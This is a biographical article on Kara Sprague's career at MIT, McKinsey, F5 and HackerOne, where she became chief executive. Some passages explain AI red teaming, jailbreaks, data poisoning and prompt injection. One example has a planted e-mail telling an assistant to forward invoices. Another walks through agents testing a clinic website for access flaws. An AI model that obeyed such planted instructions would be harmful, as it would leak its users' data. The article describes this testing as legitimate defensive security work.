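# Kara Sprague: career from McKinsey and F5 to chief executive of HackerOne

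## Education, engineering jobs and McKinsey, to 2017

Kara Sprague is an American technology executive who has been chief executive of HackerOne since 4 November 2024. HackerOne runs a platform through which organisations pay independent testers to find security flaws in their systems. Sprague earned three degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 2001 and 2004 and worked as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, Agilent Technologies and Oracle. In 2004 she joined the management consultancy McKinsey & Company, where she stayed for thirteen years. From 2017 to 2024 she held product posts at F5, which makes software and equipment for directing and protecting online application traffic.

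### What HackerOne sells

The company's best-known product is the bug bounty, a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders, called researchers or ethical hackers, for valid reports of security flaws. The organisation lists the systems they may test, known as the scope, and how much it will pay for flaws at each level of severity. For example, a researcher might log in to an online shop, change the order number in the web address and find a stranger's invoice. She would then submit the steps through HackerOne.

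Her report then goes through triage, where someone checks whether the flaw is real, new and within scope, and how serious it is, before passing it to the engineers who must fix it. An open offer of money attracts reports of every quality, and each bad one takes time to reject.

A penetration test, or pentest, is a commissioned attempt to break into a system, within an agreed scope, and report how. The customer pays for the testing whether or not it finds anything. With a bounty, the customer pays mainly for results, and the offer can stay open for years, but researchers choose where to look and may skip the dull parts of a system.

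AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system for security flaws and for harmful or unintended behaviour. A tester might try to get one customer's data out of a chatbot, or coax it into giving advice that its owner has forbidden. One common target is prompt injection, in which text planted in an AI system's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, if an assistant reads incoming e-mail and drafts replies, an attacker could send it a message telling it to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The user's request and the attacker's instruction both reach the model as text, and the model may act on the wrong one. The harm depends on what the assistant has permission to do.

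In Sprague's official biography, *Kara Sprague*, HackerOne now describes itself as a global leader in continuous threat exposure management (CTEM), an ongoing cycle of finding, confirming, ranking and fixing security weaknesses that replaces periodic audits. Bug bounties, pentests and red teaming can all contribute findings to this cycle.

### MIT and the drone thesis

Sprague earned a bachelor's degree in 2001 and a Master of Engineering in 2002, both in electrical engineering and computer science. She earned a Master of Science in Technology and Policy in 2004.

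For that last degree, Sprague wrote *Civilian Applications and Policy Implications of Commercial Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004), on how small drones could gain access to the airspace over cities and fly there at an acceptable risk. American rules made this very hard at the time. Operators had to apply to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each flight and wait 5 to 90 days, which ruled out emergency use. The FAA also wanted drones to be as safe as manned aircraft, but its analyses started from the safety of the people on board, and drones carry no people.

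To estimate the danger to people on the ground, Sprague used a formula that she credits to Roland Weibel:

fatalities per hour = failures per hour × (lethal area × population density) × chance of death if exposed

The lethal area is the ground on which a falling drone could kill someone. Weibel approximated it by the drone's frontal area. His target was one death in 100 million flight hours.

An invented example shows how a safer route can make up for a less reliable drone. The drone fails once in 1,000 hours, its lethal area is 0.1 square metres, and the district holds 0.01 people per square metre. Along a busy street, half of those exposed would die, and the formula gives one death in 2 million hours. Over rooftops, the buildings would shield all but one in a hundred, and the formula gives one death in 100 million hours, which meets the target. To match that on the street route, the manufacturer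 would have to make the drone fifty times as reliable, with one failure in 50,000 hours.

Sprague thought Weibel's inputs were too coarse for a city. Census figures count people where they live, so some blocks in busy urban centres have a recorded population of zero. She proposed combining detailed digital maps with route-planning software, and estimated that where buildings cover much of the ground, a low-risk route would need to be at most about 41 percent longer than the direct one. She illustrated this with a sample path across the MIT campus, but did not calculate how much the path reduced the risk.

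She proposed different rules for each class of vehicle, since a high-altitude aircraft and a ten-pound helicopter pose different dangers. For small urban drones, she wanted local trials. Cities already regulated construction cranes, which occupy the same airspace, and she suggested that cities or FAA regions test their own drone rules for a fixed period. The FAA would then combine the most effective ones into a national framework.

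She also wanted drones to be traceable to their owners. MIT's research helicopter, the subject of her 2002 thesis, had completed three rolls without pilot input in November 2001, but was built from a hobby craft and commercial parts worth about $40,000. Anyone could build something similar to carry dangerous goods. She proposed making radio links traceable and tracking sales of inertial measurement units, the motion sensors that a drone needs to fly itself and that few people could make at home.

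### Engineering jobs

Little is recorded about Sprague's engineering jobs, all of which she held before joining McKinsey in 2004. According to Worth's *Kara Sprague*, a magazine profile from her consulting years, she was on the technical staff of Oracle, the database company, and worked on hardware, firmware and software at Hewlett-Packard and at Agilent, a maker of measuring instruments. The jobs are undated, but they were probably short or overlapped with her studies, since she finished degrees in 2001, 2002 and 2004.

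### McKinsey, 2004 to 2017

Sprague's thirteen years at McKinsey are better documented because she published at least five articles there, with bylines that give her rank. All five have co-authors, so their arguments can't safely be attributed to her alone.

In January 2008 she was a consultant in the San Francisco office. *Eight Business Technology Trends to Watch* (Manyika, Roberts and Sprague, 2008) described how companies were using technology to change the way they did business, including by handing work to outsiders. One example was TopCoder, a network of software developers. A customer explained what software it wanted and offered prizes to the developers who did the best job, which cost less than employing experienced engineers. The article also described drawbacks to relying on outsiders: a company gives up some control over innovation and intellectual property, and has to compete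 for the attention of the most capable contributors. Bug bounties also pay outsiders by result, but no record links the article to her move to HackerOne sixteen years later.

By early 2012 she was an associate principal, and her subject was cloud computing, in which organisations rent computing as a service without having to own the machines. *How governments can get ahead in the cloud*, which she wrote with Nichols, sets out a procedure for public agencies. An agency should sort its applications, which might number in the thousands, into 30 to 50 "workloads" such as e-mail or human resources, and score how well the present system serves each one. Those served poorly are the first candidates to move. For each of these, the agency first considers renting finished software, then a platform on which to run its own applications, then bare computing power. If none of these is worthwhile, the workload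 stays where it is. The agency then compares each workload's needs on 14 points of security and manageability with what each type of cloud offers. Nichols and Sprague expected many agencies to start with private clouds or ones shared among agencies. They estimated that an agency could save 20 to 30 percent of its whole IT budget, but did not show the calculation.

Later that year, Kaplan, Rezek and Sprague addressed security in *Protecting information in the cloud*, arguing that companies should not simply refuse to use the cloud. They thought bans could backfire, because employees who want online storage buy it by credit card and may well pick a less secure version than the company would have chosen. They conceded that moving everything into one private cloud creates a richer target, whereas scattering data over many old systems limits what any single breach can expose. But a central platform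 lets managers spot trouble earlier and apply a fix everywhere at once. They advised companies to sort data by sensitivity, place each workload accordingly, and have business leaders share in weighing risk against savings. The advice is sensible, though it came from a firm that was guiding clients through cloud projects.

The byline of the second 2012 article calls her a principal, which also helps to date her partnership. The earlier article, written before a mid-2012 federal deadline, calls her an associate principal, so she was very probably promoted that year. "Principal" was McKinsey's old word for partner, according to a former McKinsey consultant on PrepLounge, a forum for people applying to consulting firms. A forum answer is weak evidence, but McKinsey's bylines are consistent with it. In 2014 they used ranks including principal and director, and by late 2017 they used associate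 partner and senior partner. Sprague was therefore a partner for roughly the last five of her thirteen years at the firm. MITCNC's alumni profile, *Kara Sprague*, lists only "McKinsey&Company - Partner" without dates, which a reader could easily take to cover all thirteen years.

As a principal, she co-led McKinsey's global cloud practice and helped lead its work on software, services and IT infrastructure. Worth also credits her with a leading part in a multi-year programme to modernise McKinsey's internal technology. Her clients were mainly companies that sold software products and services, and she advised them on strategy, bringing products to market and building new businesses.

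Sprague belonged to McKinsey's Growth Tech Practice, which served technology companies with 50 to 500 employees and revenues of $20 million to $200 million. Its projects usually lasted four to six weeks, compared with three months or longer for a normal McKinsey engagement. In McKinsey's *Think big. Grow smart*, she said that such a company is "going to die a slow death" if it does not grow fast enough. She said that many level off and wait for growth to return, but that it returns for very few.

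The research behind that remark appeared in April 2014 as McKinsey's *Grow fast or die slow*, which Sprague wrote with Eric Kutcher and Olivia Nottebohm. They examined about 3,000 software and online-services companies active between 1980 and 2012. Only 28 percent had reached $100 million in annual revenue, 3 percent had reached $1 billion, and 17 companies had passed $4 billion. Companies growing by more than 60 percent a year when they reached $100 million were eight times as likely to reach $1 billion as those growing by less than 20 percent.

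The paper also concluded that, below $4 billion in revenue, faster growth adds twice as much to a company's market value as better profit margins do. Its figures put the ratio nearer 1.6. Among companies weak on both measures, market value grew 14 percentage points a year more slowly than the industry average. Companies with strong growth but weak margins did about 23 points better than that group, and companies with strong margins but weak growth did 14 points better. Because these figures compare groups of companies, they cannot establish that a given company would gain as much by changing course. The growth categories also left out any company that went bankrupt, or that was acquired within two years of reaching the revenue threshold. This could make fast growth look more valuable than it was if the fastest growers also failed more often.

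Her last post at McKinsey was head of the technology, media and telecom practice for the Western Region. MITCNC places the role immediately before her departure, and the board biography from Trimble, a positioning-technology company where she is a director, also mentions it. Neither source gives a starting date. In 2016, while still at McKinsey, she joined the board of Girls Who Code, a non-profit that teaches girls to program, and served until 2022.

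The fifth article came out in November 2017, after she had left for F5, and its byline identifies her as an alumna of the San Francisco office. *Ten trends redefining enterprise IT infrastructure* (Elumalai, Sprague and colleagues, 2017) listed cybersecurity among the trends readers would already know. Four in five technology executives reported that their organisations were struggling to mount a solid defence, and many companies could not hire enough security experts, so they were paying outside firms to manage their security. The tenth trend was artificial intelligence, which her four earlier articles had not covered. The article dealt mainly with AI infrastructure, including the specialised chips that machine learning needs and the large cloud providers that were beginning to rent AI to other businesses.

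## Product executive at F5, 2017 to 2024

Sprague joined Seattle-based F5 in 2017 and stayed for seven years. She started as head of its main product line and finished in charge of all its products.

### What F5 makes

F5's equipment and software sit in front of an organisation's applications. Suppose a bank runs its mobile app on twenty servers. A customer's phone connects to F5's product, which decrypts the request, checks it for signs of an attack and passes it to a server with spare capacity. If a server fails, the product sends its traffic to the others. Large organisations have hundreds or thousands of applications, so building these functions into each one isn't practical, as F5's *Form 10-K* (2017), its annual filing with the US securities regulator, points out.

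An application delivery controller (ADC) is a device or program that does this work for many applications at once. BIG-IP, F5's family of ADCs, comes as hardware or software and is used mainly for older applications that run as one large program. NGINX, which F5 bought in 2019, is a lighter web server and traffic manager for newer applications made up of many small services. According to F5's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), the open-source version of NGINX powers hundreds of millions of websites and applications. F5 also sells Distributed Cloud Services, which is largely software as a service (SaaS), meaning that F5 runs the software and customers subscribe to it over the internet.

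### From general manager to chief product officer

Sprague's first post was senior vice president and general manager of the ADC business. F5 (2018) announced the appointment in January 2018, after she had started work. She was in charge of planning and marketing the ADC products and accountable for their success from development to sales. F5 had just created the job, along with a matching one for security, which went to Ram Krishnan. Both reported to François Locoh-Donou, who had become chief executive in April 2017.

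She became an executive vice president in 2019, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Her next post in F5's announcements is executive vice president for application delivery and enterprise product operations, with responsibility for BIG-IP, NGINX and product operations across the company. F5's releases do not include her start date in this job.

F5 named her its first chief product officer on 15 December 2022 (F5, 2022). She became responsible for the entire portfolio, including the security products and Distributed Cloud Services. F5 asked her to expand its SaaS products and make it simpler for customers to run and protect applications across several clouds.

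FinancialReports' *F5, INC. — Director's Dealing 2024* (2024), a copy of a share-dealing form from November 2024, lists Sprague as general manager of Application Services, almost two years after she became product chief. This is probably an earlier title that nobody had updated on the form.

### Moving from hardware to subscriptions

When Sprague arrived, most of F5's revenue came from BIG-IP, VIPRION (a larger modular system) and their related services. Customers were moving applications into public clouds such as Amazon's, where they could not install their own hardware. F5's answer was its Virtual Edition, a software-only version of its products that dated from 2011. It was generally slower than the hardware, but customers could start a new copy for each application and move it between their own data centres and a public cloud.

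In 2017, more than 90 percent of F5's product development staff already worked on software, but the company sold much of that software inside its own machines. Much of the task was therefore to change how F5 packaged and charged for its software.

Sellers like subscriptions because the income recurs, but a subscription can take years to bring in as much as a permanent licence. For example, a hypothetical customer might pay $30,000 a year instead of $90,000 once for a permanent licence. The seller collects $60,000 less in the first year, matches the licence price in the third, and earns more only if the customer stays for a fourth.

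F5's fiscal year ends on 30 September, so fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2024 make a good before-and-after comparison for Sprague's tenure. F5 published much of this comparison in its 2024 annual report. Most of the other figures come from transcripts of its results calls: Statementdog's *F5 Inc (FFIV) 2017 Q4 法說會逐字稿* for 2017 and AllMind AI's *Q4 2024 F5 Inc Earnings Call* (2024) for 2024. The 2017 hardware figure is product revenue minus software revenue.

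| | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $2.1 billion | $2.82 billion |
| Services | $1.1 billion | $1.54 billion |
| Products | $965 million | $1.27 billion |
| Hardware, within products | about $843 million | $537 million |
| Software, within products | $122 million | $735 million |
| Software as a share of product revenue | 13% | 58% |
| Subscriptions as a share of software revenue | 20% | 85% |
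| Recurring revenue as a share of total revenue | 52% | 76% |

Software revenue grew sixfold, while hardware revenue fell by more than a third. The gain in software was about twice the loss in hardware, so total product revenue rose by 32 percent. Because of these product figures, F5 calls itself a "software-led" business. But software made up only 26 percent of its total revenue in fiscal 2024, while services, including maintenance, consulting and training, made up more than half.

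Fiscal 2024 also makes the shift to software look somewhat larger than it was. New hardware orders rose that year, but hardware revenue fell 20 percent, partly because F5 had filled an unusually large backlog of orders the year before. F5's growth rates imply that software was about half of product revenue in fiscal 2023. If hardware revenue had then held steady, software's share in fiscal 2024 would have been about 52 percent.

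Progress was slower in SaaS, which F5 had told Sprague to expand when it promoted her. SaaS and managed services brought in $193 million in fiscal 2024, 5 percent less than the year before. F5 attributed the decline largely to its planned retirement of older services and said its core services were still growing. Distributed Cloud Services, launched in February 2022, had more than 800 customers by October 2024, a third of them new to F5. But most of F5's subscription revenue, about $431 million, came from fixed-term licences for software that customers ran themselves.

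### How much of the change was hers

When Locoh-Donou promoted Sprague in 2022, he publicly called her "a key driver" of F5's expansion into software, and when she resigned he called her "a driving force" behind it. Chief executives usually praise colleagues on such occasions, so the remarks are weak evidence of what she did. F5 told shareholders in its *Fiscal Year 2023 Proxy Statement*, published in January 2024, that Locoh-Donou himself had led the transformation.

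The strategy also predates her influence. In its fiscal 2017 results announcement, F5 said it expected software to be a key driver of product revenue from 2018. Other executives were also responsible for important parts of the work. Tom Fountain, the chief strategy officer, ran acquisitions from early 2018, before F5 bought NGINX, and Chad Whalen ran worldwide sales until September 2024.

F5's annual security revenue passed $1 billion shortly before Sprague became chief product officer. Some of that revenue probably came from products she already ran, since BIG-IP includes firewalls and other security software.

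Sprague deserves credit for running F5's main product lines during the change, and F5 credited her leadership with giving customers more ways to buy and deploy its products. Company totals can't show how much software revenue would have grown under someone else.

The same caution applies to HackerOne's (2024) statement, when it announced her appointment, that at F5 she had "helmed a product business of $1.3 billion annual revenue". F5's total revenue in fiscal 2024 was about $2.8 billion. HackerOne's figure matches F5's product revenue, which Quartz's *F5 Inc. (FFIV) Annual 10-K Report* (2024) gives as $1,272.8 million, and excludes $1,543.3 million from services. HackerOne published its release before that fiscal year ended, so it may have used the 2023 figure, which also rounds to $1.3 billion. Either way, the figure is accurate as the revenue from the products she oversaw, but it does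 not mean that she ran a separate company of that size or managed the sales force.

### Statements on security and AI

In July 2023 Sprague described her job for Tech Brew's *Coworking* (2023), a series about readers who work with new technology. She said she developed and brought to market products that help organisations deliver and secure their applications and APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Her aim was to make securing them "ridiculously easy", a phrase she reused in the title of a company blog post in February 2024.

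F5's *Blog posts by Kara Sprague* lists fifteen posts from June 2018 to July 2024. Many promote a company theme, such as "adaptive applications" that would automatically grow, shrink, defend and repair themselves.

Two of the posts deal with F5's own security practices. In November 2021 she announced that F5 would disclose flaws in its software on a fixed quarterly schedule. This let customers plan for the updates, although a flaw found just after one disclosure date might stay private for almost three months. In July 2024 she and Samir Sherif announced that F5 had taken the Secure by Design pledge of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). More than 150 companies had taken the pledge, which commits software makers to building security into their products. Sprague's only recorded part in F5's commitment is as co-author of the announcement.

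Only one of the fifteen posts mentions AI in its title or summary. In April 2024 she presented F5 research on how AI, APIs and the use of several clouds were changing what customers needed from application security. She also spoke to *Cyber Magazine* at an F5 event in London about using AI and machine learning to make applications simpler to deliver and protect. F5's products already used machine learning to find unusual API traffic and to tell bots from human visitors.

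By October 2024, F5 saw AI systems as a new source of demand for the products Sprague had been running. It told investors about three uses: moving data into models during training, balancing traffic inside data centres built for AI, and protecting models in use with its firewalls. One customer, a conglomerate with a connected-vehicle business, had chosen F5 to balance the flow of data from its storage systems to the computers training its models. All three uses involve carrying or filtering traffic. AI red teaming and bug bounties do not appear in the summaries of Sprague's F5 posts.

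### The Trimble board and her departure

While still at F5, Sprague became an independent director of Nasdaq-listed Trimble on 5 February 2024. Trimble (2024) had announced her appointment on 30 January. Rob Painter, the chief executive, cited her experience in driving growth and changing how a company brings its products to market. She kept the seat when she moved to HackerOne, and Trimble still listed her as a director in August 2026.

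F5 disclosed Sprague's coming departure on 3 September 2024. In its press release, F5 (2024) said only that she would leave in November to become chief executive of "a private technology company", but HackerOne announced her appointment the same day. She probably gave notice on 27 August, the event date in the index entry for the *Form 8-K* that F5 filed with the regulator on 3 September (SEC, 2024).

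F5 reorganised its leadership at the same time. Fountain became chief operating officer, and Whalen became chief revenue officer, adding marketing to his responsibility for sales. Kunal Anand, who had recently joined the leadership as chief technology officer, became chief technology and AI officer, in charge of company-wide AI strategy. The appointments took effect immediately, but none of the three men took Sprague's title, and F5 began an external search for a new chief product officer. The share-dealing form shows that Sprague made her last transaction as an F5 executive on 1 November, three days before she started at HackerOne.

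## Chief executive of HackerOne and the turn to AI products, 2024 to early 2026

Sprague became chief executive of HackerOne on 4 November 2024, succeeding Mårten Mickos, who had held the post since November 2015 and stayed on as a strategic adviser. Before joining HackerOne, Mickos ran Eucalyptus, a cloud software company that Hewlett-Packard bought, as Darrow reported in *Serial CEO Marten Mickos Joins HackerOne* (2015).

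### The appointment

When HackerOne announced the change on 3 September 2024, board member Bill Gurley, a general partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, explained the choice by saying that the best enterprise companies were "increasingly seeking out product-oriented leaders". Sprague said her priorities were to expand the platform for enterprise customers, invest in and enlarge the community of researchers, and keep the trust of customers, partners and researchers.

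HackerOne also said that its pentesting and AI red teaming business had grown by 200 percent in the previous twelve months, and vulnerability findings and payments to researchers by 120 percent. All of that growth happened under Mickos. HackerOne gave no dollar amounts and reported pentesting and AI red teaming together, so it isn't possible to tell from the 200 percent figure how much of the new business came from AI. Hai, the company's AI assistant, was also on the market before Sprague arrived.

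### From "human-powered security" to exposure management

In September 2024 HackerOne called itself "the leader in human-powered security". By October 2025, an announcement carried by SecurityInformed (2025) described it as "a pioneer in offensive security solutions". Offensive security means looking for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. Late in 2025 the company hired Stephanie Furfaro to run revenue and Stacy Leidwinger to run marketing, according to SecurityInformed's *HackerOne*, a page of company news, which by then described the company as a pioneer in continuous threat exposure management (CTEM). In a letter to the British government on 27 February 2026, however, HackerOne (2026) still described itself as a leader in offensive security.

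The change widens what the company can sell. A bug bounty gives a customer a confirmed report, but the customer still has to rank that flaw against hundreds of others, fix it and check the fix. A CTEM supplier helps with all of those steps, and software can do much of the work.

HackerOne continued to mention its researchers when describing itself, but began to put AI first. In 2024 it spoke of combining their creativity with "cutting-edge AI", and in January 2026 of uniting "agentic AI solutions" with their ingenuity. Sprague was responsible for the new direction as chief executive, but her own part in designing the products is unclear. Nidhi Aggarwal, the chief product officer, usually explains them in the main product announcements.

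### Testing AI systems

HackerOne sells tests of AI systems and uses AI to test ordinary software. The first business includes AI red teaming, in which people do most of the testing. In its letter to the British government, HackerOne said that independent researchers should attack the model and the product built around it, including its connections to other systems. They should start before launch and continue afterwards, because an AI system changes as its owner retrains it or gives it new tools.

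HackerOne argued that conventional scanners do not reliably catch problems such as prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its rules) or data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). It also recommended bounties for harms that are not security flaws, citing a public contest Twitter ran in 2021 in which outsiders looked for bias in one of Twitter's algorithms.

AI agents also began doing part of this work in March 2026, when HackerOne launched Agentic Prompt Injection Testing (HackerOne, 2026). The agents send a planned series of attacks to a customer's AI system to test its defences. HackerOne sells this alongside testing by human experts.

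Sprague used figures from a 2025 company report to show that demand was growing. In BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’*, she said that AI vulnerabilities had risen by more than 200 percent in a year and prompt injection by 540 percent. These figures are based on counts from HackerOne's own platform. According to HackerOne's *From Guardrails to Proof*, the report's platform data covered all active customer programmes from July 2024 to June 2025.

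The number of AI vulnerabilities reported rises when more customers ask for AI testing, even if AI systems are no less secure. The report put the growth in AI programmes at 270 percent, while Sprague spoke of "nearly three times last year's pace", or growth of about 170 percent. By either figure, AI programmes grew roughly as fast as AI vulnerabilities, so wider testing could explain most of the overall increase. It could less easily explain the much steeper rise in prompt injection.

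### A safe harbour for AI research

Outsiders who test an AI system without permission run a legal risk. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. HackerOne introduced its Gold Standard Safe Harbor the same year. A company that adopts it states in advance that it considers such research authorised and will not take legal action over it.

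Both protections were written with security flaws in mind. HackerOne defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". Someone who gets a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose of medicine, or to rank job applicants differently by sex, has found a serious fault, but it may not be a security flaw. They may also have broken the chatbot's terms of service by trying. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance before writing its own framework.

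Academics had described the same gap. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued that AI companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed faults. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

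On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it makes these commitments:

- It treats good-faith AI research as authorised and refrains from legal action.
- It grants limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid the testing.
- It supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

The commitments cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls. A retailer could therefore authorise tests of its own shopping assistant, but could not stop the supplier of the underlying model from closing the researcher's account. Adopting the framework also does not change a programme's scope. Sprague argued for the framework by saying that "if AI systems aren't tested under real-world conditions, trust erodes quickly."

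HackerOne did not name any adopters of the AI safe harbour at the launch or in its guidance for customers. The guidance mentions General Motors, John Deere, the UK Ministry of Defence and the United States Postal Service, but as examples of organisations that offer safe harbour in general. The older safe harbour is on by default for new programmes, but customers have to switch the AI version on. Those that do display a badge on their HackerOne page.

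The largest AI developers had their own, tighter arrangements. According to Johnson, OpenAI selects members of its testing network from applicants and commissions their work, which for some is only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and the company asks researchers not to disclose what they find without notifying it. Neither company responded to Johnson's questions about HackerOne's framework.

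### Hai, HackerOne Code and agentic pentesting

Hai began as a copilot, an assistant that responds to requests. A customer's security engineer could have it explain a technical report, summarise it for managers or suggest a fix. HackerOne also offers Hai to researchers, who can write in their own language and get a draft in English, or upload a screenshot and have Hai extract the commands. Hai runs on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which HackerOne uses through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic is also a HackerOne customer.

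In October 2025 HackerOne presented Hai as a team of four agents that work on incoming reports. One looks for critical risks, and another finds duplicates. A third checks that reports are complete and consistent, and the fourth brings up relevant history, such as how the customer handled a similar flaw.

The evidence for the best-known figure on Hai's benefits, a 75% cut in validation time, is thin. In the October announcement, a security architect at one customer, Veterans United Home Loans, said Hai had cut the time to validate a report from 20 minutes to 5. Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* presents the same reduction as a general result. HackerOne also said that users saved "up to" 40 hours a month or more, which doesn't show how much a typical user saved.

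HackerOne Code became generally available at the same time. It uses AI with human oversight to look for flaws in source code before release, and it suggests fixes inside the tools developers use. Finding a flaw at that stage means the customer doesn't have to pay a bounty for it later.

Agentic pentesting goes further, because the agents carry out attacks themselves. HackerOne previewed it in October and launched it on 26 January 2026. The company says specialised agents handle reconnaissance, authentication, vulnerability analysis and proof of exploitation, and adjust their plans as they learn about the target. They must also stay within the agreed scope, their permitted access and request rate limits.

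Suppose a clinic orders a test of its patient website. One agent maps the site and finds a page that displays appointment records. Another logs in with two test patient accounts the clinic supplied. A third finds a number in each record's web address and flags that the site may not check who is requesting the record. An agent then logs in to the first account and requests the second account's record. If the record appears, the agent saves the request and response as proof, and a human expert confirms the finding before the clinic's engineers receive it. A customer can also share its source code, which the agents search for patterns that suggest where to attack.

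HackerOne (2026) said that agents could finish days of manual work in hours, leaving the experts to check whether findings were real. It said it had evaluated the product on public and proprietary benchmarks and in customers' live systems, but it published no scores with the launch.

### The dispute over training data

HackerOne wrote in the launch announcement that its agents were "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence" drawn from years of testing real enterprise systems, but did not explain where this intelligence came from. Researchers had been sending the company reports for more than a decade, often with working attacks in them. The announcement led some to ask whether those reports had been used to train the agents. If so, they had helped to build a product that might take over their work, and had been paid only the original bounties.

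Earlier marketing had suggested the same thing. In October 2025 HackerOne said that insights from more than 500,000 validated vulnerabilities guided Hai, and in Anthropic's account Aggarwal talked about combining Claude with "our unmatched dataset of vulnerabilities".

Sprague denied the charge in February 2026, saying that HackerOne does not train generative AI models on researchers' submissions or confidential customer data, either itself or through third parties. She described Hai as a way to speed up validated reports and rewards, not as a replacement for researchers, according to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*, which summarises reporting by The Register. Two rival platforms, Intigriti and Bugcrowd, said they did not train AI models on researchers' data either. Both hold researchers responsible for what they submit with the help of AI tools.

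Her denial was consistent with HackerOne's first statement on responsible AI, from 2023, in which the company said that it did not train its models on private data and supplied that data only while a model was being used.

HackerOne can run researchers' reports through AI every day without training a model on them, because it can supply the reports as context instead. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the change affects every later use by every customer. Context is text that a program gives the model with a particular task. When Hai checks for duplicates, for example, software can fetch earlier reports from the same customer's programme and give them to the model with the new one. The model compares them, and its weights stay the same. HackerOne says that Hai can fetch only what the person using it has permission to see, and that the models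 keep nothing afterwards.

HackerOne's later statements differ in ways that affect what researchers can rely on. In *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (April 2026), Singh and Prins promised that the company would not train or otherwise improve generative AI or large language models on "confidential customer or researcher data". Sprague's earlier promise not to train on researchers' submissions was not limited to confidential ones. Many reports become public after the customer has fixed the flaw, and the April wording seems to leave HackerOne free to train on those. The product's technical documentation is stricter. It rules out using customer or researcher data to improve generative models or AI agents, and does not limit this to confidential data.

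HackerOne's *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026), which took effect on 11 May 2026, are less restrictive. The company needs a customer's consent to train generative AI on what the customer provides, but it may use the same material to train other machine learning models, such as one that predicts whether a report is a duplicate. This is hard to reconcile with Singh and Prins's claim, elsewhere in their statement, that confidential data is not used to train "our models" of any kind. The terms define customer material broadly enough that it may include researchers' reports.

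Under separate terms, researchers give HackerOne a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use their submissions for its business purposes, including to "provide and develop" its products (HackerOne, 2026). The terms do not ban AI training, and they refer readers to the company's documentation for how it uses AI. The no-training promise to researchers therefore rests mainly on policy pages, not on the licence.

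No public evidence shows that HackerOne trained a generative model on private reports, but Sprague did not explain in her denial what the "exploit intelligence" was. According to The CyberSec Guru's blog analysis *What Happened to HackerOne?*, the company later said that it came from frameworks written by its experts, continuing research, industry standards and experience gained from the researcher community, and that confidential data was not reused. If so, "trained" was a loose word for giving agents methods that people had written down. A researcher's technique could still reach the agents if an expert learned it from reports and turned it into a general test.

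### Enterprise sales and researchers' trust

The dispute continued after Sprague's denial because some researchers saw it as part of a longer decline. Joel Margolis, who has hunted bugs for bounties since 2017, argued this in an essay later in 2026, also called *What Happened to HackerOne?*. *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, summarises his objection to the company's shifting account of AI training. HackerOne had advertised another product, Continuous Testing, as trained on "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data" and the customer's own bounty findings, and its co-founders withdrew the claim only after researchers protested. Margolis connected this to a corporate shift that began in 2020, and advised companies to build their own bounty platforms with modern language models instead of paying HackerOne's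 fees.

The newsletter's author thought Margolis was wrong about the triage agent, because an off-the-shelf model can sort reports without special training and the agent threatens the jobs of triage staff, not researchers. But he thought a bounty platform would be illogical not to build testing agents from its data, since agents bring better margins than independent contractors and are easier to control. That gives researchers a reason to want binding promises, whatever HackerOne does now.

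Much of the shift came before Sprague. According to The CyberSec Guru, HackerOne built its early reputation on live hacking events, with 20 held in 12 cities by the end of 2019 and more than $7 million paid in bounties. By January 2022 investors had put in nearly $160 million, and the company needed large contracts. It later moved from taking a percentage of each bounty towards subscriptions, and under Mickos it cut about 12 percent of its staff in 2023. Enterprise buyers tend to want predictable costs and proof of compliance, while researchers care more about fair triage and pay. Sprague inherited that conflict, and the AI agents intensified it because they can do some of the researchers' work as well as process their reports.

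HackerOne responds that AI should amplify human judgement, not replace it. Singh and the co-founder Michiel Prins say that, by default, no agent can pay a bounty or change a programme's scope without human approval, and that HackerOne logs what its agents do for people to review. The company has also put its own AI systems in scope for its bug bounty. These safeguards address agents' mistakes, but not who profits when a technique one researcher discovered becomes a test run against thousands of systems. Prins has suggested that HackerOne could one day pay the discoverer for that wider use. The company calls this a vision for the future and has not put it into practice.

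## AI-generated bug reports and Sprague's case for human researchers, 2026

The dispute over training data peaked in the same month that researchers began sending HackerOne large numbers of reports written with AI. In *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026), Tony Lee, who runs the company's triage teams, dates the change to February 2026, when more capable models came out and reports across the bug bounty industry began to rise by more than 100 percent.

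### More reports at the same valid rate

Submissions to HackerOne grew 76 percent year on year and reached a record in March. The company confirmed about 25 percent of them as exploitable and said this share had held steady. In May, Sprague discussed the figures with McKinsey, her former employer, in *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*. She said HackerOne had seen "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports, in the past, but the steady share showed that the number of real flaws reported was also growing.

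The arithmetic supports both Sprague and the people who complained of more noise. If 100 reports become 176 and 25 percent are valid in both cases, the customer learns of 44 real flaws instead of 25, and someone has to reject 132 invalid reports instead of 75. The flaws were also more serious on average. Critical and high-severity flaws made up 32 percent of them, up from 26 to 28 percent, so in this example their number would double from about 7 to 14.

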